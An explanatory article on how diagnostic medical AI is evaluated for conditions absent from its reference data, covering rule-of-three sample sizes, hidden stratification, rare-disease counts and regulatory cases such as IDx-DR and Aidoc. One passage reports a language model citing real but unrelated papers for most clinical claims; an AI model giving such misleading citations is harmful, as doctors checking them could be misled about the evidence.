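# Evaluating medical AI on conditions missing from its reference data

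## What a reference dataset is and how conditions come to be missing from it

Diagnostic AI is software that estimates which diseases are present from something a clinician would normally read, such as a chest X-ray, a tissue slide or a photograph of the retina. Before anyone relies on such a model, its developers or an outside group test it on a reference dataset, a collection of cases with accepted correct answers, and publish a score based on how well the model's answers match. That score applies only to the conditions in the dataset. The model still produces an output when a patient has one of the thousands of other recognised conditions, but nobody has measured how good that output is.

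### How a model gets its score

The reference standard is the method used to determine the correct answer. It can be a single test such as a biopsy, a period of follow-up, a panel of experts, or a rule that combines several of these. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medical devices, defines it in *Statistical Guidance on Reporting Results from Studies Evaluating Diagnostic Tests* (2007) as the best available way of telling whether a condition is present. The opinion and practice of doctors, laboratories and regulators determine which way counts as best. The FDA took this definition from STARD, a set of rules for reporting studies of diagnostic accuracy. *The STARD-AI reporting guideline for diagnostic accuracy studies using artificial intelligence* (Sounderajah, Guni and Liu, 2025) is a version of STARD for AI.

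In *Doctor's Orders*, Schweikhard, Kosanke and colleagues (2024) tested a commercial program, InferRead DR Chest, on the chest X-rays of 477 adults at a German university hospital. For each X-ray, the program scores every condition on its list between 0 and 1. One of those conditions is pleural effusion, fluid in the space around the lung. Two radiologists found it in 66 patients. The researchers counted the program's answer as positive for effusion when the score was above 0.3083.

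| | Radiologists: effusion | Radiologists: no effusion |
|---|---|---|
| Program: positive | 57 | 56 |
| Program: negative | 9 | 355 |
| Total | 66 | 411 |

Sensitivity is the share of people with the condition whom the model flags, here 57 of 66, or 86.4%. Specificity is the share of people without the condition whom the model clears, here 355 of 411, also 86.4%. Both figures change with the threshold. At a threshold of 0.1429, the model flagged 63 of the 66 effusions, but its specificity dropped to 63%. The area under the curve (AUC) does not depend on any one threshold. It is the probability that the model scores a random patient with the condition above a random patient without it. Guessing gives an AUC of 0.5, and a perfect ranking gives 1. The AUC for effusion was 0.92.

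Each of these figures is for a single condition. The program was trained on 17 abnormalities, but the study checked only seven of them, so there are no figures for the other ten. Good scores on single conditions also don't guarantee a good reading of the whole image. With the thresholds that best balanced sensitivity and specificity, the program got all seven conditions right in only 78 of the 477 patients.

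The columns of the table depend on the radiologists, who often disagreed. They first read all the images separately, and their findings matched for 274 patients. For the other 203 (43%), they reread the images together and agreed on an answer. More than half of the positive findings in the final reference standard (119 of 226) came from these joint readings. Effusion was one of the easier conditions, while 30 of the 43 tumours came from the joint readings.

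Disagreement this large occurs at more than one hospital. In *Improving reference standards for validation of AI-based radiography*, two panels of three radiologists each read about 1,100 chest X-rays for six findings. On a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect, agreement between individual readers was 0.51 for fractures and for enlarged hearts, and 0.18 for lung nodules. The two panels' majority votes agreed more closely, but agreement on nodules was still only 0.37.

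A "true positive" in the table means that the program and the radiologists agreed. If the program spots a fracture that both radiologists overlooked, the study counts it as a false positive. Schweikhard and colleagues acknowledge that in their own study, a program with perfect sensitivity and specificity would be exactly as good or as bad as the two people who set the standard. They would have liked to check the answers against laboratory results, pathology and, for patients who died, autopsy reports. Most studies, including theirs, have no such independent check.

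### Why conditions go missing

Many conditions are too rare to collect in large numbers. *PadChest* (2019) describes a Spanish collection of more than 100,000 chest X-ray studies. Fourteen of them show dextrocardia, a heart that points to the right, and another 14 show the Chilaiditi sign, a loop of bowel lying between the liver and the diaphragm. Physicians labelled only four of the dextrocardia studies and six of the Chilaiditi studies by hand. Test sets are usually much smaller, because expert labelling is slow, so they contain almost no cases of rare conditions. *CXR-LT 2026 Challenge* (Dong, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes a competition on rare chest findings whose organisers looked for such cases. Their external test set of 79 images still had only three infarctions and one case of osteopenia, or thinned bone. With one case, measured sensitivity can only be 0% or 100%.

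The people who build datasets also leave rare conditions out on purpose. *PediCXR* (Pham, Nguyen and colleagues, 2023) contains 9,125 chest X-rays of children in Vietnam, and the committee that drew up its labels chose conditions partly for their prevalence. Many of the remaining diagnoses went under "other diseases". Later users of the data may shorten the list again. *Three-Stage Framework for Accurate Pediatric Chest X-ray Diagnosis* moved the less common diagnoses into that category and reported on six categories in all. A child with a rare disease may therefore be in the data even though no published figure refers to that disease.

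Rare conditions are not always harder for a model to detect. ChestX-ray14, a widely used American collection, has 12,375 training images with infiltration (a hazy patch in the lung) and 128 with hernia. Yet in *Rethinking weakly supervised localization on chest radiographs* (2026), three models had AUCs of 0.81 to 0.83 on the rarest group of findings and 0.73 to 0.76 on the most common, probably because the rare findings in that collection look distinctive. Dong and colleagues report the opposite trend in their competition, though they used average precision, which depends partly on how common a finding is in the test set. A model's performance on a rare condition without test cases is therefore unknown, and it would be wrong to assume that the model fails.

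New diseases are missing because nobody has images of them yet. In March 2020, Cohen, Morrison and Dao (2020) pointed out in *COVID-19 Image Data Collection* that there were several large public sets of ordinary chest X-rays but none of COVID-19 for computational use. They started one with images already public on websites and in papers. By April it held 123 frontal X-rays, according to *Review of Artificial Intelligence Techniques in Imaging Data Acquisition, Segmentation and Diagnosis* (2020). That survey described the public data as still too few and too poor for training and testing. By June the collection held hundreds. This was about the most favourable case possible, because the pandemic produced patients around the world at once.

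A condition can also be in the dataset but hidden, because it has no label of its own and is grouped into a broader class. Oakden-Rayner, Carneiro and colleagues (2019) named this problem in *Hidden Stratification Causes Clinically Meaningful Failures in Machine Learning for Medical Imaging*. For instance, a "lung cancer" label covers solid and subsolid tumours, and central and peripheral ones, which differ in appearance and behaviour. A model's overall score mostly reflects its performance on the most common subtype.

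Their best-known example is pneumothorax, air trapped between the lung and the chest wall. A model trained on ChestX-ray14 detected it with an AUC of 0.87. A radiologist reviewed the cases it missed and found that many were patients without a chest drain, the tube doctors insert to treat the condition. The team then labelled every pneumothorax in the test set as drained or undrained, and found that the model's AUC was 0.94 with a drain and 0.77 without. Four in five of the test cases had a drain, so the overall AUC mostly reflected patients already being treated, while the model did worst on untreated patients, whose lives were at risk. A hip-fracture model had a similar but smaller gap, catching 98.1% of fractures overall and 90.0% of the subtle ones.

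Relabelling the test set by subtype, as the team did for drains, reveals such gaps without relabelling the much larger training set. This method only works for subtypes that somebody has thought of, and a new treatment or disease can make the list out of date. Researchers were still working on the problem in 2026. *Beyond Metadata* (2026) and *Revealing Hidden Failure Modes in Chest X-ray Classification via Spectral Domain Analysis* (2026) both start from the limitation that splitting test cases by recorded attributes can miss failures linked to unrecorded ones.

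The remaining conditions have a name and plenty of patients but no test that establishes who has them. Sometimes experts can construct a standard. The FDA accepts diagnoses of lupus and rheumatoid arthritis made by published rheumatology guidelines, and for other conditions it allows a panel to draw up criteria, provided the panel works independently of the new test's results. Where no panel can do this, the agency asks developers not to use the terms sensitivity and specificity. Developers do the same calculations but call the results positive and negative percent agreement, because two methods can agree and both be wrong. In other cases, a good standard exists but is impractical to apply to every patient. Developers may then apply it to only some patients, but the simple formulas in the table above give biased answers, and a statistician has to correct for the patients who were not checked.

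### Missing from training and missing from testing

Developers normally divide their cases into a training set, from which the model learns, and a test set, which they hold back to score it. A condition is *unseen* if it is absent from the training data, and *uncovered* if the reference dataset has no cases of it or too few to measure performance. A very rare disease will often be both, but a condition can be either one without the other.

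Pham and colleagues split their X-rays at random into 7,728 for training and 1,397 for testing. As a result, 13 of the 36 findings on their list, and four of the diagnoses, occur in the training set but not in the test set. Among them are pneumothorax, with four training cases, and lung tumour, with five. A model trained on these data would get the same test score whether it recognised every pneumothorax or none. In one task of the competition that Dong and colleagues describe, the organisers barred entrants from training on labelled examples of six findings, including goitre and scoliosis, and then tested for those six. These findings were unseen but covered by the test, so the results showed whether a model failed on them.

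A model may fail on an unseen condition for lack of training examples, although what it learned from other conditions may be enough. More training data might help. The model may also work well on an uncovered condition, but without test cases nobody would know if it didn't. Extra training cases don't solve this unless someone sets some aside for testing. That is a hard choice for a disease with a dozen known images, because any image used for training can't be used for testing.

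### What can happen to the patient

One patient in the German study, a 52-year-old man, had a tumour, enlarged lymph nodes and a partly collapsed lung. The program scored the lymph nodes at 0.88 and the collapse at 0.72, both well above their thresholds. It gave the tumour 0.39, slightly under the threshold of 0.42, and pneumonia 0.96. Tumours were on the program's list, so this was an ordinary miss. But a program whose developers had never included tumours could have given the same scores for the other three conditions, so his case helps distinguish the errors that an absent condition can cause.

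The error that looks mildest is omission, where the program correctly reports the lymph nodes and the collapsed lung but omits the tumour. A wrong but familiar label is harder to catch. Here the label was pneumonia, with a score close to certainty, and Schweikhard and colleagues concede that pneumonia was reasonable to consider given the shadow at the base of his left lung. A doctor who accepted the label might lose weeks treating an infection. The last error is a false "normal". If the tumour had been his only abnormality and every score had stayed below its threshold, a program that sorts X-rays into normal and abnormal could have cleared him, perhaps without a radiologist looking at the image. In his case, the score for the lymph nodes would have sent the X-ray to a radiologist.

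Careless use of a dataset can encourage this last error. In the training data that Dong and colleagues prepared, an image whose only abnormality lies outside their 30 categories has a zero in every column. They warn that images with all zeros have not been confirmed as normal, but a developer who overlooked the warning could train a model to report such patients as normal.

There are three main ways to handle conditions missing from the reference data. One is to exclude them, so that the manufacturer claims only the conditions it has tested and writes that limit into the intended use, the legal statement of what the device is for. Another is to extrapolate the model's performance on them from its measured performance on other conditions. The third is to refer cases the tests haven't covered to a clinician and let the model handle the rest.

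## Why no test set can cover every condition

To cover a condition, a test set needs enough cases to estimate how often the model misses it. For many rare diseases, that is more cases than doctors have ever described.

### How many cases one condition needs

Suppose a model misses a condition in a fraction p of the patients who have it. If a test set contains n of these patients, the chance that the model catches all of them is (1 − p)ⁿ. A perfect result therefore doesn't prove that p is zero. To see how large p could still be, statisticians look for the value at which a perfect result would have only a 5% chance of happening:

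(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking natural logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln(0.05), which is about −3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so p is about 3/n, a result known as the rule of three. If a model catches all n cases, its developers can be 95% confident that it misses no more than about 3/n of such patients.

A developer who wants to show a miss rate under 5% therefore needs 60 cases without a miss. If one scan in 100,000 shows the condition, finding 60 cases takes about 6 million scans. The table gives the exact bounds for other numbers of cases.

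| Cases, none missed | Highest miss rate at 95% confidence | Scans needed if 1 in 100,000 shows the condition |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 78% | 200,000 |
| 3 | 63% | 300,000 |
| 10 | 26% | 1 million |
| 34 | 8.4% | 3.4 million |
| 60 | 4.9% | 6 million |
| 300 | 1.0% | 30 million |

According to *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals*, regulators require the rule to put an upper limit on the risk of a side effect that never appeared in a drug's trials. The rule also works for subgroups, with n as the number of patients in the subgroup, so 60 cases of pneumothorax in patients with a chest drain give no bound for patients without one, who need 60 cases of their own. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* restricts the 3/n shortcut to samples of more than 30. Below that it overstates the bound, and for three cases it gives 100% instead of 63%. The same guidance calls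 for checking how thoroughly researchers looked for side effects before they reported none. In diagnostic AI, the equivalent weak point is the reference standard, because a case that the experts overlooked can't count as a miss by the AI.

Sixty cases is the minimum, and it is enough only if the model misses none. If the model misses one case, the developer needs 93 cases to show the same 5% limit, and with two misses 124. Even a good model can easily miss a case. One that truly misses 2% of patients has only a 30% chance of getting through 60 cases without a miss. A higher confidence level also requires more cases. *Statistical design considerations for pilot studies transitioning therapies* recommends a formula for zero events that works at any confidence level. At 99%, the 3 in the rule becomes 4.6, which raises the minimum to about 90 cases.

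A specialist clinic may already have 60 patients with the condition, so finding them doesn't have to mean scanning 6 million people. But those patients have been diagnosed, so their disease is probably more advanced or more typical than in the patients a model will be used on in routine work, and the bound only holds for patients like the ones in the test.

### How many conditions there are

The most widely used list of rare diseases comes from Orphanet, a database run by a team in Paris. *The Orphanet Nomenclature and Classification of Rare Diseases for Improved Patient Recognition* (Lucano, Lagorce and colleagues) reports that the list had 6,527 rare disorders in July 2025. About 85% of rare diseases affect fewer than one person in a million. At that rate, a country of 60 million people would have fewer than 60 patients with any one of these diseases.

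The list also keeps changing. Since 2020 Orphanet has added an average of 123 disorders a year and retired 44. Orphanet can add a disorder once the literature describes two unrelated patients, or two relatives if the genetic cause is clear. If those two patients were the whole test set and a model got both right, its miss rate could still be as high as 78%.

Other counts are higher. Angelman Syndrome News' *List of Rare Diseases Tops 10,000* reports that patient advocates count 10,867 rare diseases and expect 250 to 280 new ones a year. Yang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *A Specialized Large Language Model for Clinical Reasoning and Diagnosis*, also give a figure of well over 10,000. The total depends partly on whether subtypes count as separate diseases. Orphanet lists 1,084 subtypes separately, and its count would be 7,611 if it included them.

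For many rare diseases, even a worldwide collection of images would be too small. Nguengang Wakap, Lambert and colleagues (2019), in *Estimating cumulative point prevalence of rare diseases*, found 2,496 diseases in Orphanet whose frequency was known only from reports of individual cases. Those reports described 85,680 cases, or about 34 per disease. For a disease with 34 cases, if a model were tested on usable images of every patient and made no mistakes, the 95% upper confidence bound on its error rate would still be 8.4%.

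A test set could leave out most rare diseases and still cover nearly all rare-disease patients. In the same study, more than 98% of people with a rare disease had one of 390 diseases. Sixty cases of each would make a test set of 23,400, which is large but imaginable. The study estimated that 263 to 446 million people have a rare disease, so the remaining 2% would be roughly 5 to 9 million people. These figures also exclude rare cancers, infections and poisonings, which are among the conditions a radiologist would most want a model to catch.

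Radiologists mostly report findings, which need their own list. One of the longest lists used for testing has 366 findings chosen by radiologists: 210 on scans of the abdomen and pelvis, 92 on chest CT, 29 on head CT and 35 on breast MRI. Agrawal, Liu and colleagues (2025) used it in *Pillar-0* to test a foundation model of the same name for CT and MRI scans. Some findings overlap (the abdominal list includes hiatal hernia twice, in slightly different words), and many entries are devices or traces of surgery. A finding such as consolidation (lung tissue filled with fluid or other material) also has many possible causes, so a good score on it doesn't show how well a model does on a particular disease.

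Conditions also occur together. The 92 chest findings form 4,186 pairs and 125,580 groups of three, while the Pillar-0 test set has 10,646 chest CTs. One scan can contain many of these combinations, and a test set doesn't need 60 cases of each, because most never occur or make no difference to the model. But it is hard to know in advance which ones matter, as pneumothorax with a chest drain did in the study by Oakden-Rayner and colleagues.

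A disease can also take atypical forms or affect different parts of the body in different patients. Lucano and colleagues placed 1,096 disorders primarily under neurology, but 2,492 have major neurological involvement. A disease that affects both the nervous system and other organs may appear on a brain scan in one patient and a chest X-ray in another, and a model's results on one are little guide to how it will perform on the other.

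### Estimating how much a test set misses

No one can list every condition that is absent from a test set, but it is possible to estimate how often a patient with an absent condition will turn up. *Missing data as data* applies the rule of three to events that never appear in a set of reports. After n reports without an event, its true rate could still be as high as 3/n. The same rule works for a single named condition, so one that is absent from 10,000 scans could be present in up to 3 of every 10,000 patients.

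For all absent conditions taken together, the standard tool is the Good–Turing estimate, named after the mathematicians I. J. Good and Alan Turing, who worked on it as wartime codebreakers. It needs only two numbers, the number of cases in the set and the number of conditions that occur in it exactly once:

chance that the next patient's condition is new ≈ conditions seen once ÷ number of cases

When each scan has one diagnosis, removing a scan at random and treating it as the next patient gives an estimate of how often a new condition will appear. The removed scan's condition is new to the remaining scans only if it occurred once in the full set, so the chance of this is the number of single-case conditions divided by the number of scans. If 40 conditions occur once in a set of 10,000 scans, the estimate is 40/10,000, or 0.4%. A hospital network that reads a million scans a year could then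 expect about 4,000 patients whose condition isn't in the test set.

That figure is approximate because, with only 40 single-case conditions, chance alone could move it by a third or more in either direction. If a scan can show several conditions, the formula gives the average number of new conditions per scan, which is somewhat higher than the share of patients affected. The formula also leaves out conditions that are in the set but have too few cases to measure, including those 40, so the share of patients with an uncovered condition is larger than 0.4%.

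A more serious problem is that the estimate assumes the test set is a random sample of the patients the model will be used on, and few test sets are. Grouping rare diagnoses under "other diseases", as in PediCXR, removes the single-case conditions that the formula counts, so the estimate could be near zero even when many conditions are missing. Seeking out rare cases, as the CXR-LT organisers did, can make it too high. The estimate also can't account for changes after the data is collected, so one based on chest X-rays from early 2019 would not have reflected the arrival of COVID-19.

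Enlarging the test set reduces the number of missing conditions, but slowly. A condition present in one scan in 100,000 has a 90% chance of being absent from a random set of 10,000 scans, and a 37% chance of being absent from a set of 100,000. A set of a million scans will almost certainly include the condition, but only in about ten scans. Even if the AI detects the condition in all ten, its true miss rate could still be as high as 26% (the 95% upper confidence bound).

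### How far coverage has gone

Agrawal and colleagues labelled scans for Pillar-0's 366 findings using a tool called RATE, which relies on reports that radiologists had already written. Having experts label every scan by hand would have been impractical. The radiologists on the team wrote yes-or-no questions such as "Is there porcelain gallbladder?". For each scan, a language model reads the report and answers the questions. If the report doesn't mention a finding, the label is "no". This produced labels for 218,217 scans from one Californian hospital system, including 31,367 in the test set.

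To check the labels, radiologists reviewed 20 reports for each kind of scan, 80 in total, and agreed with the tool every time. By the rule of three, up to about 4% of reports could still contain an error. The check is much weaker for rare findings, because a random sample of 80 reports would rarely include one. It also compared the labels only with the reports. If the original radiologist overlooked a finding or didn't think it worth mentioning, the label is wrong even though the tool read the report correctly. Agrawal and colleagues acknowledge this source of error.

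Their original list had another 23 questions, which appear in the results without a score because no scan in the test set had a positive answer to any of them. These questions cover conditions such as hepatic adenoma (a benign liver tumour), autoimmune pancreatitis and a lymphoma associated with breast implants. Some of the gaps have simple explanations. For example, two of the missing conditions are childhood tumours, and all the patients were adults.

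A question needed only one positive case to be kept, and some of the scores seem to rest on very few. For a mass in the windpipe, the AUCs of five models ranged from 0.03 to 0.91. With a single positive case, the AUC is the share of negative scans that the model ranked below it. So although 366 findings have a published score, fewer must have a reliable one.

Models that diagnose from written case descriptions cover far more diseases. In *A specialized reasoning large language model for accelerating rare disease diagnosis*, Chen, Zhou and colleagues (2026) trained a model, RaDaR, on cases of 5,877 diseases, but nearly 2,000 more were absent. Published case reports supplied 49,170 of the training cases, but these covered only 3.5% of the diseases that affect fewer than one person in a million. Language models wrote another 104,666 synthetic cases from lists of each disease's known features,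 which raised that share to 33%. Nobody had compiled such a list for the diseases still absent.

All of that describes coverage in training. For their main test set, Chen and colleagues took up to three real cases per disease and reached 3,727 diseases, leaving out at least 2,150 that RaDaR had trained on. For a disease with three test cases, a perfect score is compatible with a miss rate of up to 63%. The team could report accuracy for groups of diseases but had far too few cases to do so for most individual diseases. Synthetic cases can't fill this gap, since they contain only features that someone has already recorded. A model could do well on them by knowing the textbook description, which real patients often don't match.

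Other collections are smaller. Yang and colleagues combined five of them into what they call the largest rare-disease test to date. It has 11,146 cases, an average of fewer than two for each disorder on Orphanet's list. Including 60 for each would take about 392,000 cases. One of the five collections, a public set of 5,213 cases, covers only 378 disorders, according to Chen and colleagues. Yang and colleagues also point out that the public sets mostly contain tidy lists of symptoms compiled after patients were diagnosed, and lack the incomplete and confusing records that doctors have before they reach a diagnosis.

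Rarity alone doesn't determine which diseases a test set includes. For *The Provenance Gap in Clinical AI*, Ahmed, Dusanic and colleagues (2026) needed test cases for six neuromuscular diseases, including Duchenne muscular dystrophy and Guillain-Barré syndrome, which neurologists know well. They found none of the six among the 1,122 cases in four subsets of RareBench, a public collection of rare-disease cases, so they wrote 36 scenarios of their own.

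### What larger collections can and cannot fix

Pooling helps when the patients exist but are spread across many hospitals. Pillar-0's test had no positive case of biliary cystadenoma, a rare cystic tumour of the bile ducts, but when Agrawal and colleagues ran the same questions on scans from Stanford, they found at least one. Automatic labelling makes pooling practical, since another hospital's reports take little work to process. But a finding present in one scan in 100,000 would appear only about once in the 107,923 chest CTs that the Californian hospital system contributed from 2001 to 2025. Reaching 60 test cases would take about 56 collections of that size, even if none of the cases were used for training.

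Pooling data cannot supply cases of a disease that has only just appeared. RATE's chest questions include one about COVID-19, which nobody could have written in 2019 or answered from that year's reports. Many of the diseases added to Orphanet's list, however, affected patients before anyone described them. Those patients' scans may be in an archive, but the reports give another diagnosis or none. Finding the scans means going back to the patients, often with a genetic test.

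A larger test set doesn't solve the problem for conditions that doctors can't confirm. A report records what the radiologist thought, and many of RATE's questions are worded accordingly, for example "Is primary tuberculosis suspected?". More reports would add more suspicions without showing which were right. If a model agreed with the radiologist in 60 out of 60 cases, we could put an upper limit on how often the two disagree, but not on how often the model misses the disease. Orphanet has a code for patients who still have no diagnosis after a full investigation. A dataset could include any number of these patients and still have no correct answer to score a model against.

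### Free-text output

So far the model has answered questions from a fixed list, so its only possible errors are missing a finding or reporting one that isn't there. Many newer models write a report or a diagnosis in their own words. They can name any disease, including one that no test case has, and they can name the right disease but get its side, size or change since the last scan wrong. RATE's yes-or-no labels don't directly assess where a finding is or how it has changed over time.

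Some of these errors cannot occur in a fixed-list model. Ahmed and colleagues told several language models to cite a research paper for every clinical claim. The model that cited most, Claude Opus 4.6, gave 577 different references, and 79% of them were real papers from unrelated fields. A doctor who looked one up would find that the paper existed and might not notice that it was about something else.

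Scoring free text is also harder. When RaDaR named a broader category than the correct disease, Chen and colleagues gave partial credit if the category contained fewer than ten disorders. An answer more specific than the recorded diagnosis scored zero, even though it might have been right. Ahmed and colleagues tried matching keywords automatically and found that 70% of the clinical features their program had marked as missing were in the text in different words. A typical answer in their study contained 28 clinical claims, and they estimate that checking them all by hand would take about 70 minutes. At that rate, 60 cases of a single disease would take one expert 70 hours.

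## The case for claiming only the conditions that were tested

Under device law in the United States and Europe, manufacturers already claim only the conditions they have tested. The main argument for this is that a claim needs evidence. If nobody has measured how often a program misses a disease, any figure for that disease is a guess, and a doctor reading the product's description couldn't tell the guess from a trial result.

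A model can fail on each condition for a different reason, so good results on some conditions don't show that it works on others. The pneumothorax model that Oakden-Rayner and colleagues studied did much worse on patients without a chest drain, and testing on fractures would not have revealed this. The Radiological Society of North America (RSNA, 2026) argued more generally in a letter to the FDA that "each new intended use introduces distinct failure modes", because X-rays, CT and MRI rely on different physics and have their own artefacts, and patients and risk factors differ from one disease to another. RSNA added that these failures may be silent. When a model misses a finding, its output looks the same as it would for a clear scan.

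A list of tested conditions also makes it clearer who is responsible for what. A hospital can read the list before buying the software, and if a patient is harmed, a court can compare the software's performance with the manufacturer's claims.

### How a condition gets onto the list

According to the Congressional Research Service's *FDA Regulation of AI-Enabled Devices* (2026), the FDA has authorised about 1,450 AI devices. Most came through the 510(k) route, in which the manufacturer shows that its device is "substantially equivalent" to one already on the market in intended use, technology and tested performance. Here, the intended use is the device's general job, such as alerting radiologists to urgent scans. A separate statement, the *indications for use*, names the conditions and patients the device is for. A new device can have the same intended use as an older one but different indications,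 which need their own test results.

If no comparable device exists, the manufacturer can ask for a "de novo" classification. The FDA then sets special controls, which later devices of the same type must also meet. A manufacturer that wants to add a condition later generally has to file again, unless the FDA has already accepted the change in a predetermined change control plan, which describes future modifications and how the manufacturer will assess them. These rules bind the manufacturer, but doctors may still use a device on other conditions if they judge it appropriate.

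In the EU Medical Device Regulation, the term *intended purpose* covers what the manufacturer states on the label, in the instructions for use, in advertising and in its clinical evaluation. A claim in a brochure therefore needs evidence as much as a claim on the label does. For most diagnostic software, the manufacturer hires a notified body, an organisation that national authorities have designated to assess devices. The EU has no central agency like the FDA that reviews the evidence. Software that guides diagnosis goes into a higher risk class if a wrong decision could do more harm.

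### IDx-DR: one disease and no clinician

In April 2018 the FDA authorised IDx-DR, the first AI system allowed to make a diagnosis without a clinician interpreting the images. It checks for diabetic retinopathy, damage to the blood vessels of the retina caused by diabetes. A staff member at a primary care clinic photographs each eye twice, and the software reports whether the patient has more than a mild form of the disease.

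The FDA's decision summary, reproduced on Innolitics' *IDx-DR* page, describes a trial of 900 adults with diabetes at ten primary care sites. None had symptoms or had previously been diagnosed with retinopathy. The camera operators had never photographed an eye before and received four hours of training. At the same visit, a certified photographer used a different camera to take wider images and a cross-sectional scan of the retina. Three readers at a specialist centre graded these without seeing the software's result, and their majority grade on the photographs was the main reference standard.

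The software and the reading centre both gave usable results for 819 participants. The readers found more than mild retinopathy in 198 of them, and the software detected 173 of these cases, a sensitivity of 87.4%. It correctly gave a negative result for 556 of the other 621, a specificity of 89.5%. Both figures exceeded the preset thresholds of 85% and 82.5%, although the 95% confidence interval for sensitivity had a lower bound of 81.9%. The published paper, *Pivotal trial of an autonomous AI-based diagnostic system*, gives 87.2% and 90.7%, after correcting for the trial's deliberate recruitment of patients with high blood sugar, who were more likely to have serious disease. Another 35 participants had no complete grade from the reading centre, and sensitivity would have been 80.7% if all of them had had the disease.

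Only some adults with diabetes are eligible. Digital Diagnostics' *Indications for Use*, its current US labelling, excludes pregnant patients and anyone with blurred vision, floaters or vision loss that glasses can't correct. It also excludes people who have had retinal surgery, laser treatment or eye injections, and those who have been diagnosed with certain eye diseases, such as macular oedema (swelling at the centre of the retina) or retinal vein occlusion (a blocked vein in the retina).

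The manufacturer also warns patients not to rely on the software, now called LumineticsCore, to detect any other disease. It advises them to have an eye specialist check for glaucoma in particular, which may be more common in people with diabetes. The FDA requires every later device of this type to carry a warning against screening for conditions outside its indications. Patients whose test fails may still have the disease the software looks for. In the trial, it rejected the images of 38 participants as too poor, and ten of them had the disease. When a test fails, the US labelling calls for an immediate retest or a referral, while the manufacturer's EU statement always calls for a referral.

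Much of the safety argument depends on patients following the advice to see a specialist. The FDA accepted the risk of missed retinopathy partly because patients would still see an eye specialist about the diseases IDx-DR doesn't cover, and the specialist might notice the retinopathy too. But the benefit the FDA put first was better access to screening in primary care. That access does little for patients who already see an eye specialist every year, and patients who never see one have no specialist to catch what IDx-DR misses.

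Eight years later, a newer autonomous screener, AEYE-DS, still targets only the same condition. Dvey-Aharon, Livne and colleagues tested it for more than mild retinopathy in three trials with over 1,200 patients in total (*Autonomous AI-driven point-of-care screening for diabetic retinopathy*, 2026).

### Aidoc: eleven findings, eleven tests

On January 7, 2026, the FDA cleared software from the company Aidoc that checks CT scans of the chest, abdomen and pelvis for 11 urgent findings. It runs on a foundation model, a large model trained on broad data and then adapted to particular tasks. When the software suspects a finding, it alerts the medical team so that a radiologist can open the scan sooner. Aidoc offers the 11 findings together with three for which it already had clearance (Aidoc, 2026).

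The FDA's clearance summary (2026) reports a separate test for each finding. Aidoc used 280 scans per finding from six US sites, about half of them positive, and three senior radiologists set the reference standard. Many scans were used for more than one finding, so the total was 1,769 different scans. For each finding, the software had to reach an AUC above 0.95, with sensitivity and specificity above 80%.

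| Finding | Positive scans | Sensitivity | Specificity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diverticulitis (inflamed pouches in the bowel wall) | 146 | 98.6% | 98.5% |
| Abscess in the abdomen or pelvis | 139 | 95.0% | 95.7% |
| Appendicitis | 141 | 97.9% | 97.8% |
| Bowel short of blood, gas in the bowel wall, or both | 146 | 96.6% | 96.3% |
| Kidney stone causing a blockage | 150 | 94.0% | 96.9% |
| Small bowel obstruction | 154 | 95.5% | 96.0% |
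| Large bowel obstruction | 145 | 97.9% | 99.3% |
| Spleen injury | 140 | 99.3% | 98.6% |
| Liver injury | 140 | 98.6% | 98.6% |
| Kidney injury | 140 | 98.6% | 99.3% |
| Pelvic fracture | 143 | 96.5% | 96.4% |

These are strong results, and each is based on more than twice the 60-case minimum that follows from the rule of three. For example, the software detected 139 of 140 spleen injuries (95% confidence interval 96.1% to 100%). But one row combines two findings, reduced blood supply to the bowel and gas in the bowel wall, so good results on one could hide a weakness on the other.

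Testing findings one at a time also doesn't show how often a whole scan gets a false alarm. If the 11 specificities held in routine use and the errors were independent, about 24% of scans with none of the findings would get at least one flag. The true share could well be lower, because errors probably cluster on the same scans and some of the negative test scans showed other diseases that might confuse the software. But each finding a manufacturer adds creates another chance of a false alarm.

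The narrow range of sensitivities, from 94% to 99.3%, is poor evidence that the model would do about as well on a twelfth finding. Aidoc chose the findings and trained the software on examples of them, and the company would have had little reason to submit one on which it failed.

To argue equivalence, Aidoc compared the new software with one of its earlier products, which detects only aortic dissection (a tear in the wall of the body's main artery). The older product could serve as the comparison because it does the same general job, even though it detects none of the 11 findings. Its results didn't replace tests on the new findings. Aidoc submitted its next four findings (pneumothorax, fluid around the heart, large aortic aneurysm, and shoulder fracture or dislocation) to the FDA in a separate submission.

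### a2z-Drafter: 182 findings

In November 2026, a2z Radiology AI announced EU certification for a2z-Drafter, which detects 182 findings on CT scans of the head, chest, abdomen and pelvis in adults. The findings include bleeding around the brain, aneurysms and abnormalities that need only routine follow-up. The software gives each finding a priority and supplies content for a draft report. Scarlet, a notified body, certified it in class IIb, the second-highest risk class. In the United States, the company has clearance for triage software for abdominal and pelvic CT, but not for a2z-Drafter.

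Pranav Rajpurkar, a co-founder of the company, said that each finding had been evaluated separately against criteria set in advance. That would make a2z-Drafter the best evidence so far that finding-by-finding validation can cover a large part of what a radiologist reports. But the announcement doesn't give the criteria, the number of cases or the results. Rajpurkar's description would fit a requirement of 80% sensitivity on ten cases or 95% on 150. The manufacturer doesn't have to publish a summary of clinical performance for a2z-Drafter, because EU law requires one only for implants and class III devices.

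Testing 182 findings with as many positive cases per finding as Aidoc had would take about 25,000 positive examples, although one scan can supply several. False alarms would also be harder to control. If specificity were 99% for every finding and errors were independent, 84% of scans with none of the 182 findings would get at least one false positive. At 99.9% specificity, 17% still would. Pillar-0's test covered about twice as many findings.

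### Conditions that nobody has diagnosed yet

Before running the software, a clinic can check a patient's age, whether she is pregnant and which camera it has, but it can't check for a disease that nobody has diagnosed. The labelling for IDx-DR excludes people with a diagnosis of retinal vein occlusion, but someone who has the condition with no symptoms or diagnosis still fits the intended use and gets a result.

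Doctors may also misread the absence of a flag. The FDA's letter to health care providers, *Intended Use of Imaging Software for Intracranial Large Vessel Occlusion* (2022), addressed software that flags blocked large arteries in the brain, a common cause of stroke. Reports from real-world use had suggested that some providers didn't know what the software was for. The agency reminded them that a scan without a flag may still show a blockage, and that manufacturers may not have designed or tested their products for every artery in the brain. It warned that using the software for diagnosis could lead to injury or death. The letter gives no count of such cases, so it is evidence of a misunderstanding but little evidence of how much harm followed. But a doctor who takes a missing flag to mean "no blockage" could make the same mistake about a disease the software doesn't cover.

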